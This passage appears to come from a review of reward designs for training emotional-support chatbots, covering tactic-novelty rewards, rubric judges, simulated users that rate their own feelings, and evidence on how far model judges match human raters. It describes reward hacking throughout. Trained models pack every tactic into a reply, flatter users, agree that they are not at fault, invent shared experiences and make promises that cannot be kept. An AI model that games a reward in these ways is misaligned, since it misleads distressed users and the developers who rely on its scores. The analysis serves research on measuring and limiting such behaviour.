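Here Q is the quality of the reply and D its novelty. The classifiers count how many sentences of the reply use each tactic, and the counts, with 0.1 added to each so that none is zero, become a distribution over the ten tactics. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from that of the previous turn, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

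D = Σ q(k) × log( q(k) / p(k) )

where q(k) and p(k) are the shares of tactic k in the current and previous turn, and D can't exceed 5.

If the supporter's last turn had two sentences of emotional validation and one of advice, emotional validation has a share of 2.1/4 = 0.525, advice 1.1/4 = 0.275, and each of the other eight tactics 0.025. A new reply with the same mix has D = 0. A reply with two questions and one sentence of emotional validation has D ≈ 1.36, nearly all of it from the questions. Before adding the two parts, the program rescales each one so that the lowest-scoring of the eight sampled replies gets 0 and the highest gets 1. A reply can therefore get the top novelty score even if all eight replies differ little from the previous turn.

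Q is the output of a reward model from *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), trained on 36,000 comparisons between counselling replies that were judged against a list of professional principles. The model reads the conversation and grades the reply from outside, whereas Wang and colleagues ask the simulated recipient how it feels. MINT therefore does not reward replies for lifting a simulated user's mood. It does inherit any errors in the reward model, and the 2025 paper describes reward hacking as an unsolved problem.

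Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 322 real conversations. A separate model judge then rated replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, three good and three bad, which the researchers combined into one score:

| Reward | Score, 1.7B | Score, 4B | Tactics per reply, 4B | Tactics repeated, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3.60 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 57% |
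| Quality only | 4.42 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 67% |
| Quality and novelty | 4.54 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 42% |
| Quality and variety within the reply | 3.56 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 86% |

The last row shows the version that failed, in which the researchers replaced D with the entropy of the tactics in the reply. Entropy is highest when a reply spreads its sentences evenly over many tactics, and the models learned to put nearly all ten into every reply. One of the bad qualities, talking about oneself, rose from 1.08 to 4.23 on the larger model, and the overall score fell below the untrained model's. The classifiers may have labelled every sentence correctly, but the formula rewarded using many tactics, and the quality reward in the same sum didn't prevent the models from doing so.

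Adding novelty raised the score by 0.12 points on the smaller model and 0.05 on the larger, but most of the gain over the untrained model came from the quality reward. Novelty had a clearer effect on repetition, which fell from 57% to 42% on the larger model but didn't change on the smaller. Reply length also makes the scores harder to interpret. The best models wrote about 170 words per reply and the untrained ones 70 to 75. Human supporters in the same conversations wrote about 21 words and scored only 2.90 from the judge.

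Zhan and colleagues also did not test whether the variety lasts when a model carries on a conversation by itself. They gave the models a real conversation up to some point and asked for the next message, so a human had written every earlier supporter turn. They explain that testing full conversations would mean asking distressed people to confide in the system, which would need safeguards such as access to human support.

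### Written criteria and a model judge

A rubric can cover qualities that no tag or label captures, such as whether a reply suits the person it addresses. Yuan and colleagues combine a rubric with both of the simpler checks in Kardia-R1, which makes it a good example of how the three work together.

To generate conversations, the researchers combined 671 anonymised profiles from a public forum about personality types with short descriptions of emotional situations. GPT-4o played the user, the supporter and an evaluator, and the supporter revised each reply until the evaluator passed it, up to five times. This produced 22,080 conversations of about eight turns each. The researchers sorted them by how often the evaluator had failed the replies, and used the easy ones for supervised fine-tuning and the hard ones for reinforcement learning.

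During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight candidates for each point in a conversation. Each candidate has four parts: a summary of what the user means, some reasoning, an emotion label and the reply that the user would see. Three scores between 0 and 1 then make up the reward in equal shares:

reward = (format + emotion + rubric) / 3

The format score falls with each violation of the four-part layout, and the emotion score is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. For the rubric score, the language model Qwen3-8B judges the reply on five criteria:

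- relevance to what the user wants and needs emotionally
- fluency and clarity
- empathy, meaning that the reply reflects the user's feeling and offers support
- consistency with the intended persona and tone
- safety

A program combines the five judgements and scales the result to between 0 and 1. GRPO then uses the eight rewards as usual. None of the criteria directly penalises endorsement, which matters for how the released model treats users who are in the wrong.

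Weighting the format, label and rubric scores equally gives the label a lot of influence. Suppose two candidates have a perfect format. One has the wrong label and an excellent reply with a rubric score of 0.9, so its reward is (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.63. The other has the right label and a mediocre reply with a rubric score of 0.5, so its reward is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83. Training would favour the mediocre reply. With equal format scores, a candidate with the wrong label can at best tie with one that has the right label, and only if their rubric scores are 1 and 0. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a correct label doesn't show how rich or appropriate a reply is, but they still give it the same weight as the rubric.

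The gains look large next to the untrained model and small next to the fine-tuned one. These are the results for the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-mini as the judge of the last four columns:

| Training | Emotion accuracy | Relevance | Empathy | Persona | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 3.22 | 2.59 | 3.75 | 4.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 66.4% | 3.67 | 3.74 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
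| Fine-tuning, then rubric rewards | 66.5% | 3.75 | 3.79 | 4.64 | 4.66 |

Fine-tuning on the generated conversations produced almost all of the improvement in emotion accuracy and empathy. Reinforcement learning then added 0.05 points of empathy, and its largest effect was on consistency with the persona. On the smallest of the four models tested, relevance and safety were slightly lower after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone. The paper gives one figure per model and no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. GPT-5-mini also scored the same five criteria as the reward, so the evaluation can't detect anything the checklist leaves out.

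Three experts with experience in counselling or affective communication also compared replies in 160 test cases, and preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to PsyLLM, a model for mental health counselling. The preference was strongest for empathy and relevance. If the experts still disagreed after discussion, a language model made the final decision, so the results are not purely human judgments. More importantly, the experts didn't compare Kardia-R1 with its own fine-tuned version, so their preference supports the combination of data and training but can't show what the rubric contributed.

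Kardia-R1 had mixed results in tests from outside the project. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared it with its untrained base model on three benchmarks, each with three different model judges. Kardia-R1 beat the base model with every judge on SentientBench, where the model talks to a simulated user. It did worse with every judge on EQBench3, which uses role-play and the analysis of transcripts; with one judge, it scored 28.8 compared with the base model's 42.5. It also did worse on EMPA, which scores empathy over a whole conversation. Huang and colleagues ran these tests to promote a rival method, but the results are what one would expect if Kardia-R1 had fitted its own rubric and conversations closely.

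### Criteria that change from turn to turn

Like most rewards of this kind, Kardia-R1's reward uses the same weights at every point in a conversation, and Huang and colleagues object to this. Someone in distress may first need reassurance, then help in understanding what happened, and then advice. Fixed weights are a compromise between these needs, so they can give a practical plan too much credit when the person has only just started to talk, and too little once they ask what to do.

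A fixed rubric may still account for a user's changing needs, because the judge reads the conversation too. The wording of a criterion such as "relevance to what the user needs" stays the same, but what satisfies it can change during the conversation. How well this works is an empirical question, which depends on how well the judge works out the current need without being told. Huang and colleagues have a separate model state the need explicitly before any scoring.

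Their method, CARE, divides support into three dimensions. Cognitive empathy means understanding the person's situation and helping them see it more clearly. Affective empathy means recognising the feeling and offering emotional validation. Proactive empathy means strengthening the person's ability to move forward. At each turn, a model called the rubric generator reads the conversation so far and writes a new rubric, with a weight for each dimension and a few specific criteria under it. A model judge then scores every candidate reply on every criterion, and the reward is

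reward = Σ weight of dimension × average score on that dimension's criteria

with weights that add up to 1. All candidates at the same turn share one rubric, so a reply can't win because it happened to get easier criteria.

Take the person who shouted at a friend, and two possible replies. The comforting one tells them that it makes sense to feel awful after an argument with someone who matters. The practical one suggests a short apology today and offers a first sentence for it. Suppose a judge gives them these scores:

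| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Practical | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The scores below are invented, but the changing weights come from two conversations in the paper. The generator gave the most weight to affective empathy for a parent who blames themselves for a son's withdrawal, and to proactive empathy for a user struggling with a leaking pipe and an unresponsive brother. The first set of weights suits the opening message about the friend, and the second suits the same person's later message asking how to put things right.

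| Weights (cognitive, affective, proactive) | Comforting | Practical |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one third each | 0.600 | **0.667** |
| Opening message: 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | **0.660** | 0.615 |
| Later request for help: 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.540 | **0.715** |

With the changing weights, the comforting reply to the opening message scores 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.66. The practical reply scores higher at both points in the conversation under fixed weights, but only at the later point under changing weights. In a GRPO group of these two replies, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their rewards are. At the opening message, fixed weights would therefore train the model toward the practical reply, and changing weights would train it toward the comforting one.

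The example keeps the scores fixed to show the effect of the weights alone. In CARE the criteria change too, so the scores would also change. Weights between 0.25 and 0.45 can reorder only replies that are fairly close in overall quality, and a reply that is better on all three dimensions ranks higher under any of these weights.

Huang and colleagues first trained the generator to match needs to moments in a conversation, using 1,500 rubrics that a larger language model had written for existing support conversations. After this step alone, the generator gave cognitive empathy the most weight at almost every turn. They then trained it on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, with three judgements per pair. The reward was larger when the generator's rubric scored the preferred reply further above the other one. The generator also received a smaller reward when the order of its weights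 matched the support strategies in the preferred reply.

After this second stage, affective empathy led in the early turns, and cognitive empathy overtook it at around the eighth. Proactive empathy ranked third on average, so the step from understanding to advice is clearer in individual conversations than in the average trend. The reply-writing model was trained on conversations of only eight turns, so affective empathy led for nearly all of a typical one.

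Human preference is thus part of the reward again, but in a form that people can read and dispute. They can see, for example, that a rubric gave affective empathy 0.45. The rubrics match people's choices only modestly. On 166 new pairs, they scored the preferred reply higher 59.4% of the time and lower 29.1% of the time, and tied the rest. With rubrics from the same generator without training, the preferred reply scored higher 49.3% of the time. Yuan and colleagues describe rubric rewards as verifiable, while Huang and colleagues use them because they consider empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable".

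To test the method, Huang and colleagues put CARE's reward into the training loop of Wang and colleagues in place of the emotion score, and scored the resulting models with three judges. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark and judge | Untrained | Emotion score as reward | CARE as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
| SentientBench, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
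| EQBench3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| EQBench3, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 95.8 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 38.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro, the third judge, also put CARE ahead on all three benchmarks, so the judges agree on the direction, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. On EMPA, the CARE model gets 95.8 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 38.4 from GPT-5.5. Some of that difference may come from a scoring bias shared by DeepSeek models, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the replies during training. On the part of EQBench3 that measures warmth, however, all three judges scored the CARE model below the one trained on the emotion score.

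Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the rubric to see which mattered. On SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the full method scored 91.4. It scored 64.2 with changing criteria but equal weights, and 41.6 with changing weights but six fixed criteria. Changing the criteria and changing the weights both help, but changing the criteria helps more. This supports the objection to fixed rubrics, although the researchers chose the six criteria themselves and a better list might have scored higher. The score fell to 28.2 when they used the generator before it was trained on human preferences, so asking a language model to write a new rubric at each turn is not enough by itself.

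In the human test, 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations and chose among three anonymous replies, from the CARE model, the model trained on the emotion score, and a model trained with MICA, another method for support conversations. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, the emotion-score model's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. This is a clear preference, since chance would give each about 33%, but the lead is much smaller than the jump from 26.1 to 95.8 on EMPA might suggest. The annotators judged single replies as outside readers, while the main claim for a method built on changing needs is about whole conversations and the people in them.

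## The feelings of a simulated user as the reward

Labels, classifiers and rubrics all score a reply from outside the conversation. The person who shouted at a friend could tell us whether a reply helped, but a developer can't ask a real person after every reply in a training run. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had a language model play that person instead. The researchers give the model a character, a problem and a wish it must not reveal, and after each reply it rates how the character feels from 0 to 100.

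### How SAGE builds a simulated user

Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced this simulator as SAGE in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (May 2025). They designed it to test chatbots, and it was used as a reward two months later.

A language model creates each character before the conversation begins. It starts from three character traits, three sentences the character might say to a friend, and an age, all picked at random. It turns these into a persona with a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then receives a theme, such as how to break up with a partner, and a hidden intention. It uses them to write the background, which covers what happened, how the character felt at each stage, what they have tried and their current situation.

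The hidden intention is what the character really wants from the conversation. The eight possible intentions include practical advice, an attentive listener, praise for something the character did, deep empathy rather than comfort, and agreement that the character was not at fault. Every character has the same open goal, which is a heart-to-heart talk that satisfies them emotionally. The simulated user may hint at what it needs but must not reveal the hidden intention, so the chatbot has to work it out.

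The background also contains rules, written by the language model, for how the character will react. They describe which kinds of reply would fit the hidden intention and raise the character's emotion, which kinds would lower it, and how the character talks in a good, normal or bad mood. These rules are the nearest thing SAGE has to an answer key. If the person who shouted wants to be understood, the rules might reward a reply that names the guilt and penalise quick advice. If the same person wants to know what to do, the rules could do the reverse. Two characters who send the same words can therefore give the same reply different scores, which a fixed label doesn't allow. But the rules are a language model's prediction of what such a person would want, and no real person has checked them.

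Once the conversation starts, two functions run after every reply from the chatbot:

(new score, thoughts about the reply) = f_emo(character, conversation so far, old score)

(next message, thoughts about the answer) = f_reply(character, conversation so far, new score, thoughts about the reply)

Each function is a prompt to a language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default. The first prompt asks for five things: what the reply was trying to express, whether it fits the character's purpose and hidden intention, what goes through the character's mind, how the character feels about the reply, and a change in the emotion score between −10 and +10. The second prompt includes the first four of these and an instruction that depends on the new score:

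| Emotion score | Instruction to the simulated user |
|---|---|
| 100 | Thank the chatbot, say goodbye and end the conversation |
| 70 to 99 | Respond positively |
| 40 to 69 | Show no positive or negative feelings |
| 10 to 39 | Respond negatively |
| Below 10 | Say goodbye and end the conversation |

In the published example, the score started at 40, the bottom of the neutral band. A user who had been to a lot of events complained that something always felt missing, and four chatbots each replied. GPT-4o suggested a longing for deeper connection and asked which piece was missing, and the score rose to 50. OpenAI's o3 listed four possible "gaps" with exercises for closing them, and the score rose to 45. DeepSeek-R1 advised the user to notice which moments made their eyes light up, and the score fell to 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base, and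 the score fell to 30. From 40, a conversation needs at least six replies to reach 100, and four bad replies can end it.

The name "emotion score" is a little misleading. The prompt defines emotion as a mixture of feeling and participation, meaning whether the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. If the score of the person who shouted rises from 40 to 64, the character is enjoying the conversation more but may feel as guilty as before.

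Zhang and colleagues tested 18 chatbots on 100 scenarios in the spring of 2025. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first with an average final score of 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but came fourth here with 62.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test measures a social skill that general votes don't, and report that four annotators mostly agreed with the direction of the simulator's changes. The rankings could also differ because of the simulator's biases.

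The researchers looked for such preferences by having other models play the user. The ten chatbots they compared averaged 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o. The simulators ranked the chatbots similarly, with pairwise rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. In the conversations the researchers read, GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to generic comfort. Such a difference hardly changes the ranking of ten very unequal chatbots, but it matters more in training, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the chosen simulator rewards.

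### From a test to a reward

Many of the same researchers turned the simulator into a source of reward in July 2025. Wang and colleagues created 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing, with the same eight hidden intentions in both sets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. A conversation ends when the score reaches 100 or drops too low, or when it hits a limit, which is 10 turns in the main text and 8 in the appendix. The reward for the whole conversation is

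reward = final emotion score / 100

The format check applies to the "think-then-say" version, in which the policy writes down its thoughts before each reply. The control version leaves out the thinking, but its prompt, unlike the other, also asks for brief replies with everyday words, interjections and loose grammar. A difference between the two versions may therefore come partly from these style instructions.

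Here is an invented conversation with the person who shouted at a friend. The hidden intention is to find deep empathy rather than comfort, the score starts at 40, and the limit is eight replies.

| Turn | What the reply does | Reason for the change | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers a stock phrase of sympathy | It would fit any bad day | −3 | 37 |
| 2 | Names the guilt of having shouted at somebody close | This is what the user feels | +8 | 45 |
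| 3 | Urges the user to send an apology now | The user wanted to be understood first | −6 | 39 |
| 4 | Drops the advice and asks about the worst moment | The user can go on talking | +6 | 45 |
| 5 | Notices that the user was reminded of a parent's shouting | The user had only hinted at this | +8 | 53 |
| 6 | Connects the guilt with the friend's long patience | It fits the story and adds to it | +6 | 59 |
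| 7 | Remarks that everybody loses their temper | This is generic comfort | −2 | 57 |
| 8 | Suggests that the user wants the friend to know it wasn't their fault | It puts an unspoken wish into words | +7 | 64 |

The reward is 0.64. A conversation that gained three points with every reply would also end at 64 and earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the reward which replies helped.

With GRPO, Wang and colleagues sampled four conversations per scenario. If the other three scored 0.40, 0.52 and 0.76, the mean is 0.58, the standard deviation is about 0.134, and our conversation has an advantage of about +0.45. Training then makes all eight replies more likely, including the third, which lowered the user's emotion score by six points. Over many conversations the error should partly cancel, because premature advice will be more common in those that end badly, but the policy needs more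 conversations to learn this. PPO reduces the problem somewhat, since its value model can learn to predict a lower final score after such a reply. Wang and colleagues also mention using the emotion score after each reply as a reward for that turn, although they describe their experiments as using one reward for the entire dialogue.

### What the training changed

The policy improved a great deal on the simulator's own test:

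| Training | Support score | Reached 100 | Fell below 10 | General chat | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 |

The general chat test also uses a simulated user, who wants to talk about everyday things rather than a problem, and the policy had not trained on such conversations. After training, the best model scored 1.2 percentage points lower on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and its scores for programming and following instructions also changed by less than two points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 82.4 on the support test. The abstract of the version Wang and colleagues published at the 2026 ICLR conference gives the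 same main result, a rise from 13.3 to 79.2.

The gain over the untrained model is much too large to be noise, but the comparison between PPO and GRPO is less certain. The paper gives one score per method and no spread across repeated runs. One passage gives 77.7 instead of 72.0 for GRPO with thinking. On 30 test scenarios that the researchers tracked during training, GRPO with thinking reached 83.8 and PPO with thinking 79.7, so the order was reversed.

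Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the support strategies in each reply to see how the replies had changed. Praise and what they call deep empathy became much more frequent. On their frequency measure, deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 for PPO with thinking and ended at 2.1 for PPO without thinking. Advice remained rare. Early in training, the emotion score fell by about four points on average after a reply with advice, but by the end of PPO training with thinking, it rose after such replies. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy had learned when advice is welcome.

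The definition of "deep empathy" weakens the claim that the policy moved to genuine empathy. The category covers restating the user's problem and recognising a hidden intention, which require some understanding. But it also covers self-disclosure that agrees with the user's view, and stories from the supporter's own life, which a language model has to make up. The published totals don't show how much of the increase came from each of these behaviours.

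One of the paper's sample conversations shows what the reward favours. A user has presented an idea at work and the boss has called it shallow. The user's hidden intention is to receive praise and feel the other person's support. The policy trained with PPO and thinking concludes that the user needs affirmation, praises their courage and calls speaking up "leadership", but never asks what the idea was. The policy trained without thinking offers to help the user write the idea up and polish it for another attempt. The first response fits this user's hidden intention better, but a user who wanted to win the argument at the next meeting might prefer the second.

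A model judge's scores showed the same division across conversations. On scales from 1 to 5, the PPO policy with thinking scored 3.56 for empathic depth and 3.44 for insight into the user's situation, while the one without thinking did best at crafting solutions, with 3.77. Wang and colleagues also observed that policies without thinking tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

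### A harder simulated user trained worse models

Wang and colleagues built a more demanding simulated user that reveals less about its feelings and rewards a reply only if it directly addresses the user's hidden intention. The ordinary version may also respond well to general encouragement. When both versions received the same replies, the emotion score rose after 52.4% of them with the ordinary version and 33.1% with the more demanding one.

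| Simulated user in training | Thinking | Score with the ordinary user | Score with the harder user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Harder | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the harder user gave worse results on both tests, even the one that used the harder user. The policy without thinking ended at 19.8, only slightly above the untrained model's 13.3.

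Wang and colleagues suggest that the harder user gives too little feedback early on. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the policy already produces sometimes, and an unskilled policy rarely produces one that this user likes. Many conversations also end before advice would be appropriate, so the policy gets no practice in giving it. This would explain why the thinking policy became worse at crafting solutions while its empathy and insight still improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that a moderately demanding user is better for training than a very strict one.

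That conclusion is reasonable for a small model that starts with few skills. A stronger model might cope with the harder user, and a developer could start with the easy version and raise the difficulty later, but the experiment tested neither. It also doesn't show which version real people resemble. If people in distress often hide what they want, the last column of the table is more relevant, and the best policy scores about 20 points lower there.

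### The case against reward hacking

Wang and colleagues cite the variety of the simulated users and the length of the replies as evidence against reward hacking. Length matters because model judges often prefer longer answers. With PPO, the thinking policy at first wrote shorter replies than the non-thinking one, and its replies grew only after its score was already high. With GRPO, the thinking policy wrote less than the non-thinking one for most of training.

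The length result rules out one explanation, but a token count would miss flattery, agreement and invented shared experiences, which need no extra words. Varied characters make it harder to score well with a single trick, but the training and test characters share the same eight hidden intentions. A policy could learn to guess which intention a character has and respond with a matching routine. That skill might also be useful with real people, if their wishes resemble those eight. Some characters want to hear that they are not at fault, and the routine that scores best with them is to say so.

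The bigger problem is that DeepSeek-V3 plays the user in both training and testing, and also labels the strategies. The 100 test characters are new, so a high score shows that the policy has not merely memorised the training characters. But the same model generates every character's reactions, and if it reacts too favourably to certain phrases, those phrases raise the test score as well. The score alone therefore can't show whether the policy has learned to respond with empathy or to use phrases that DeepSeek-V3 favours.

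Huang and colleagues later ran tests with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The model trained on the emotion score still did much better than the untrained one on SentientBench, which is built on SAGE, but no better on EQBench3. The improvement therefore held when a different judge scored the same kind of conversation, but it didn't extend to a different kind of test.

### Separate scores, fixed steps and credit for single turns

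Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, kept the simulated user but changed almost everything about the score. Their work, from Nanjing University and the company Alibaba, appeared in June 2026. It has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios of four types:

- In Support, something bad has happened to the user, as in SAGE.
- In Defense, the user puts pressure on the model, which has to keep a boundary and stay friendly.
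- In Repair, the model has made a mistake and has to regain the user's trust.
- In Charm, the model starts a conversation with a stranger and tries to build rapport.

A single emotion score mixes the user's mood with their attitude to whoever they are talking to. EIBench tracks the two separately, each from 0 to 100. The prompt calls them anger and trust, though in Support scenarios "anger" stands for sadness or despair. Each scenario also comes with three reference values for both: the start, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. A formula converts the final value into a score between −1 and +1:

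score = (final − start) / (good outcome − start), if the value moved toward the good outcome

score = −(final − start) / (failure − start), if it moved toward the failure

Suppose a simulated user's anger starts at 70, and a good outcome would lower it to 30. The user's trust starts at 40, and a failure would lower it to 0. The model calms the user down by changing the subject whenever the quarrel comes up, and the user ends with anger at 40 and trust at 34. The anger score is (40 − 70) / (30 − 70) = 0.75, and the trust score is −(34 − 40) / (0 − 40) = −0.15. The reward is their average, 0.30. If the reward used only the anger score, it would have been 0.75.

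The second change concerns the size of each step. SAGE asks for any number between −10 and +10, and its prompt doesn't explain how a reply worth +4 differs from one worth +7. In EIBench the simulator has to choose one of four tiers with a written description:

| Change | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 points | A token gesture toward the user's point, or a small misstep |
| 3 to 5 points | It clearly addresses or mishandles the user's real concern |
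| 6 to 8 points | It shifts the user's stance, or provokes a strong negative reaction |
| 8 to 10 points | A breakthrough, an insult or a total dismissal; rare |

The prompt also includes the rules that one nice sentence should not change much and that a repeated tactic loses its effect after the second or third use. Both make it harder to collect points with stock phrases. The tiers should also make scores more consistent, because the simulator can compare each reply with a description. But a language model still judges where the boundaries between tiers fall. Zhu and colleagues did not train a policy without the tiers, or with one score instead of two, so we don't know how much either change contributes.

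The third change gives each turn its own credit. The simulator already updates anger and trust after every reply, so the training algorithm can use these updates without another judge:

turn reward = ½ × (fall in anger / 100) + ½ × (rise in trust / 100)

advantage of a turn = advantage of the conversation + 15 × (turn reward − average turn reward in the conversation)

We can apply this to the invented conversation that ended at 64. Suppose anger fell and trust rose at each turn by the number of points in the table, and the advantage of the whole conversation is still +0.45. The average turn reward is 0.03. The third reply, with its premature advice, has a turn reward of −0.06, so its advantage is 0.45 + 15 × (−0.06 − 0.03) = −0.90. The fifth reply has a turn reward of 0.08, so its advantage is 0.45 + 15 × (0.08 − 0.03) = +1.20. Training now makes the premature advice less likely and the perceptive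 fifth reply much more likely, even though both belong to the same conversation.

A conversation that goes well also has many good turns, so without subtracting the average, it would get credit once for its outcome and again for its turns. Subtracting the average makes the additions and deductions cancel out over the conversation, so only the distribution of the credit changes.

A fourth change limits how much GRPO magnifies small differences between rewards. Zhu and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce advantages of only ±0.15 and ±0.05. Differences that are probably noise then have little effect.

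The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, and repeated the training with one part of the method removed at a time. The scores are multiplied by 100:

| Training | Charm | Defense | Repair | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Full method | +37.8 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +43.5 | +22.4 |
| Without turn rewards | +22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
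| Without subtracting the average | +14.2 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +23.6 | +10.0 |
| Without the limit on near ties | +37.2 | −11.1 | +10.1 | +30.2 | +14.4 |

Turn rewards made the largest difference. The policy trained on the final score alone stopped improving after about 80 of 250 steps. A final score can work, since Wang and colleagues got a large gain from one, but here the more detailed credit was clearly better. The weight, set to 15, also needs careful tuning. Results improved as the researchers raised it from 0 to between 10 and 15, then fell at 20.

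The policy improved without writing longer and longer replies. The untrained model's replies grew from 78 characters in the first turn to 161 in the eighth, as the user became more difficult. After training, replies were longest in the third turn, at about 130 characters, and then became shorter. As in the earlier work, mathematical performance fell slightly, with accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition dropping from 70.0% to 67.9%.

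Defense was the hardest type, and all 15 released models that Zhu and colleagues tested left the user in a worse state than at the start. In one scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit. The untrained Qwen3-8B repeated the rule in nearly the same words, and the user got angrier. The trained policy asked what had gone wrong, then promised to credit the lost time and request a fix for the missing feature, and the user calmed down. This is better customer service if the company keeps those promises. But the score depends only on the user's reaction, so a promise the company can't keep would score just as high.

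Zhu and colleagues also measured how much depends on the choice of simulator, by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro play the user in the test. Each simulator favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max came third when Qwen3-Max played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came tenth and second. For the trained policies the results were these:

| Model | Gain with the training simulator | Gain with the other simulator |
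|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 (−22.4 to +22.4) | 40.3 (−23.7 to +16.6) |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3 (+3.4 to +28.7) | 13.1 (+5.8 to +18.9) |

When tested with an unfamiliar simulator, the smaller model kept about 90% of its gain and the larger one only about half. The trained 32B model beat all 15 released models with the training simulator, but would rank eighth with the unfamiliar one. For the smaller model, the losses were greatest in Support and Charm. The researchers suspect that simulators differ more in how they score warmth than in whether they detect a clear apology or a firm boundary. If so, the choice of simulator affects scores most in the kind of conversation that SAGE covers.

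The trained models also took the SAGE test, with DeepSeek-V3 as the user. The 8B model improved from 16.3 to 28.7 and the 32B model from 27.5 to 39.6. Each gained about 12 points on a test it had not trained for, far less than the 66 points Wang and colleagues gained by training on SAGE directly. The comparison is rough, because the base models differ and only a quarter of the EIBench scenarios are about support. Still, it suggests that a large part of that 66-point gain, from 13.3 to 79.2, came from practising with the same simulated user that later graded the model. Conversations with people could settle the question, but the human comparisons by Zhu and colleagues include only the 15 released models, not the trained ones.

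## How well simulated users and model judges match people

Researchers have to measure how well people agree with one another before they can tell how well a model's scores match people's judgement. If two counsellors disagree about whether a reply shows understanding, no score can match them both.

### How far people agree about empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts, crowdworkers (people paid online for short tasks) and language models rate the same 200 conversations. In each one, somebody describes a personal problem and a human supporter responds. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, which all have their own questions:

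| Dataset | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats about an assigned negative emotion | 3, on empathy, relevance and fluency | 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | Posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit | 3, on the three mechanisms of empathy | 0 to 2 |
| Perceived Empathy | An account of a difficult situation and one written reply | 9, mostly on how the reply would make the person feel | 1 to 7 |
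| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about a problem at work | 6, on what the supporter did | 1 to 5 |

Rating the 50 conversations in each dataset on that dataset's questions takes 1,050 ratings in total. Three experts each did this, giving 3,150 ratings. Two are senior professors of communication and one is a junior scholar, and all three co-wrote the paper. Three language models gave another 3,150 ratings, and crowdworkers gave 2,844. The models agreed with one another about as well as the experts did, so the main results use only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

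The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E)

O is how often each pair of ratings occurred, E is how often it would occur by chance, and w is the squared difference between the two ratings. On a five-point scale, w is 1 for ratings of 4 and 5, and 16 for ratings of 1 and 5.

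The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The medians hide large differences between questions:

| What the question asks about the reply | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
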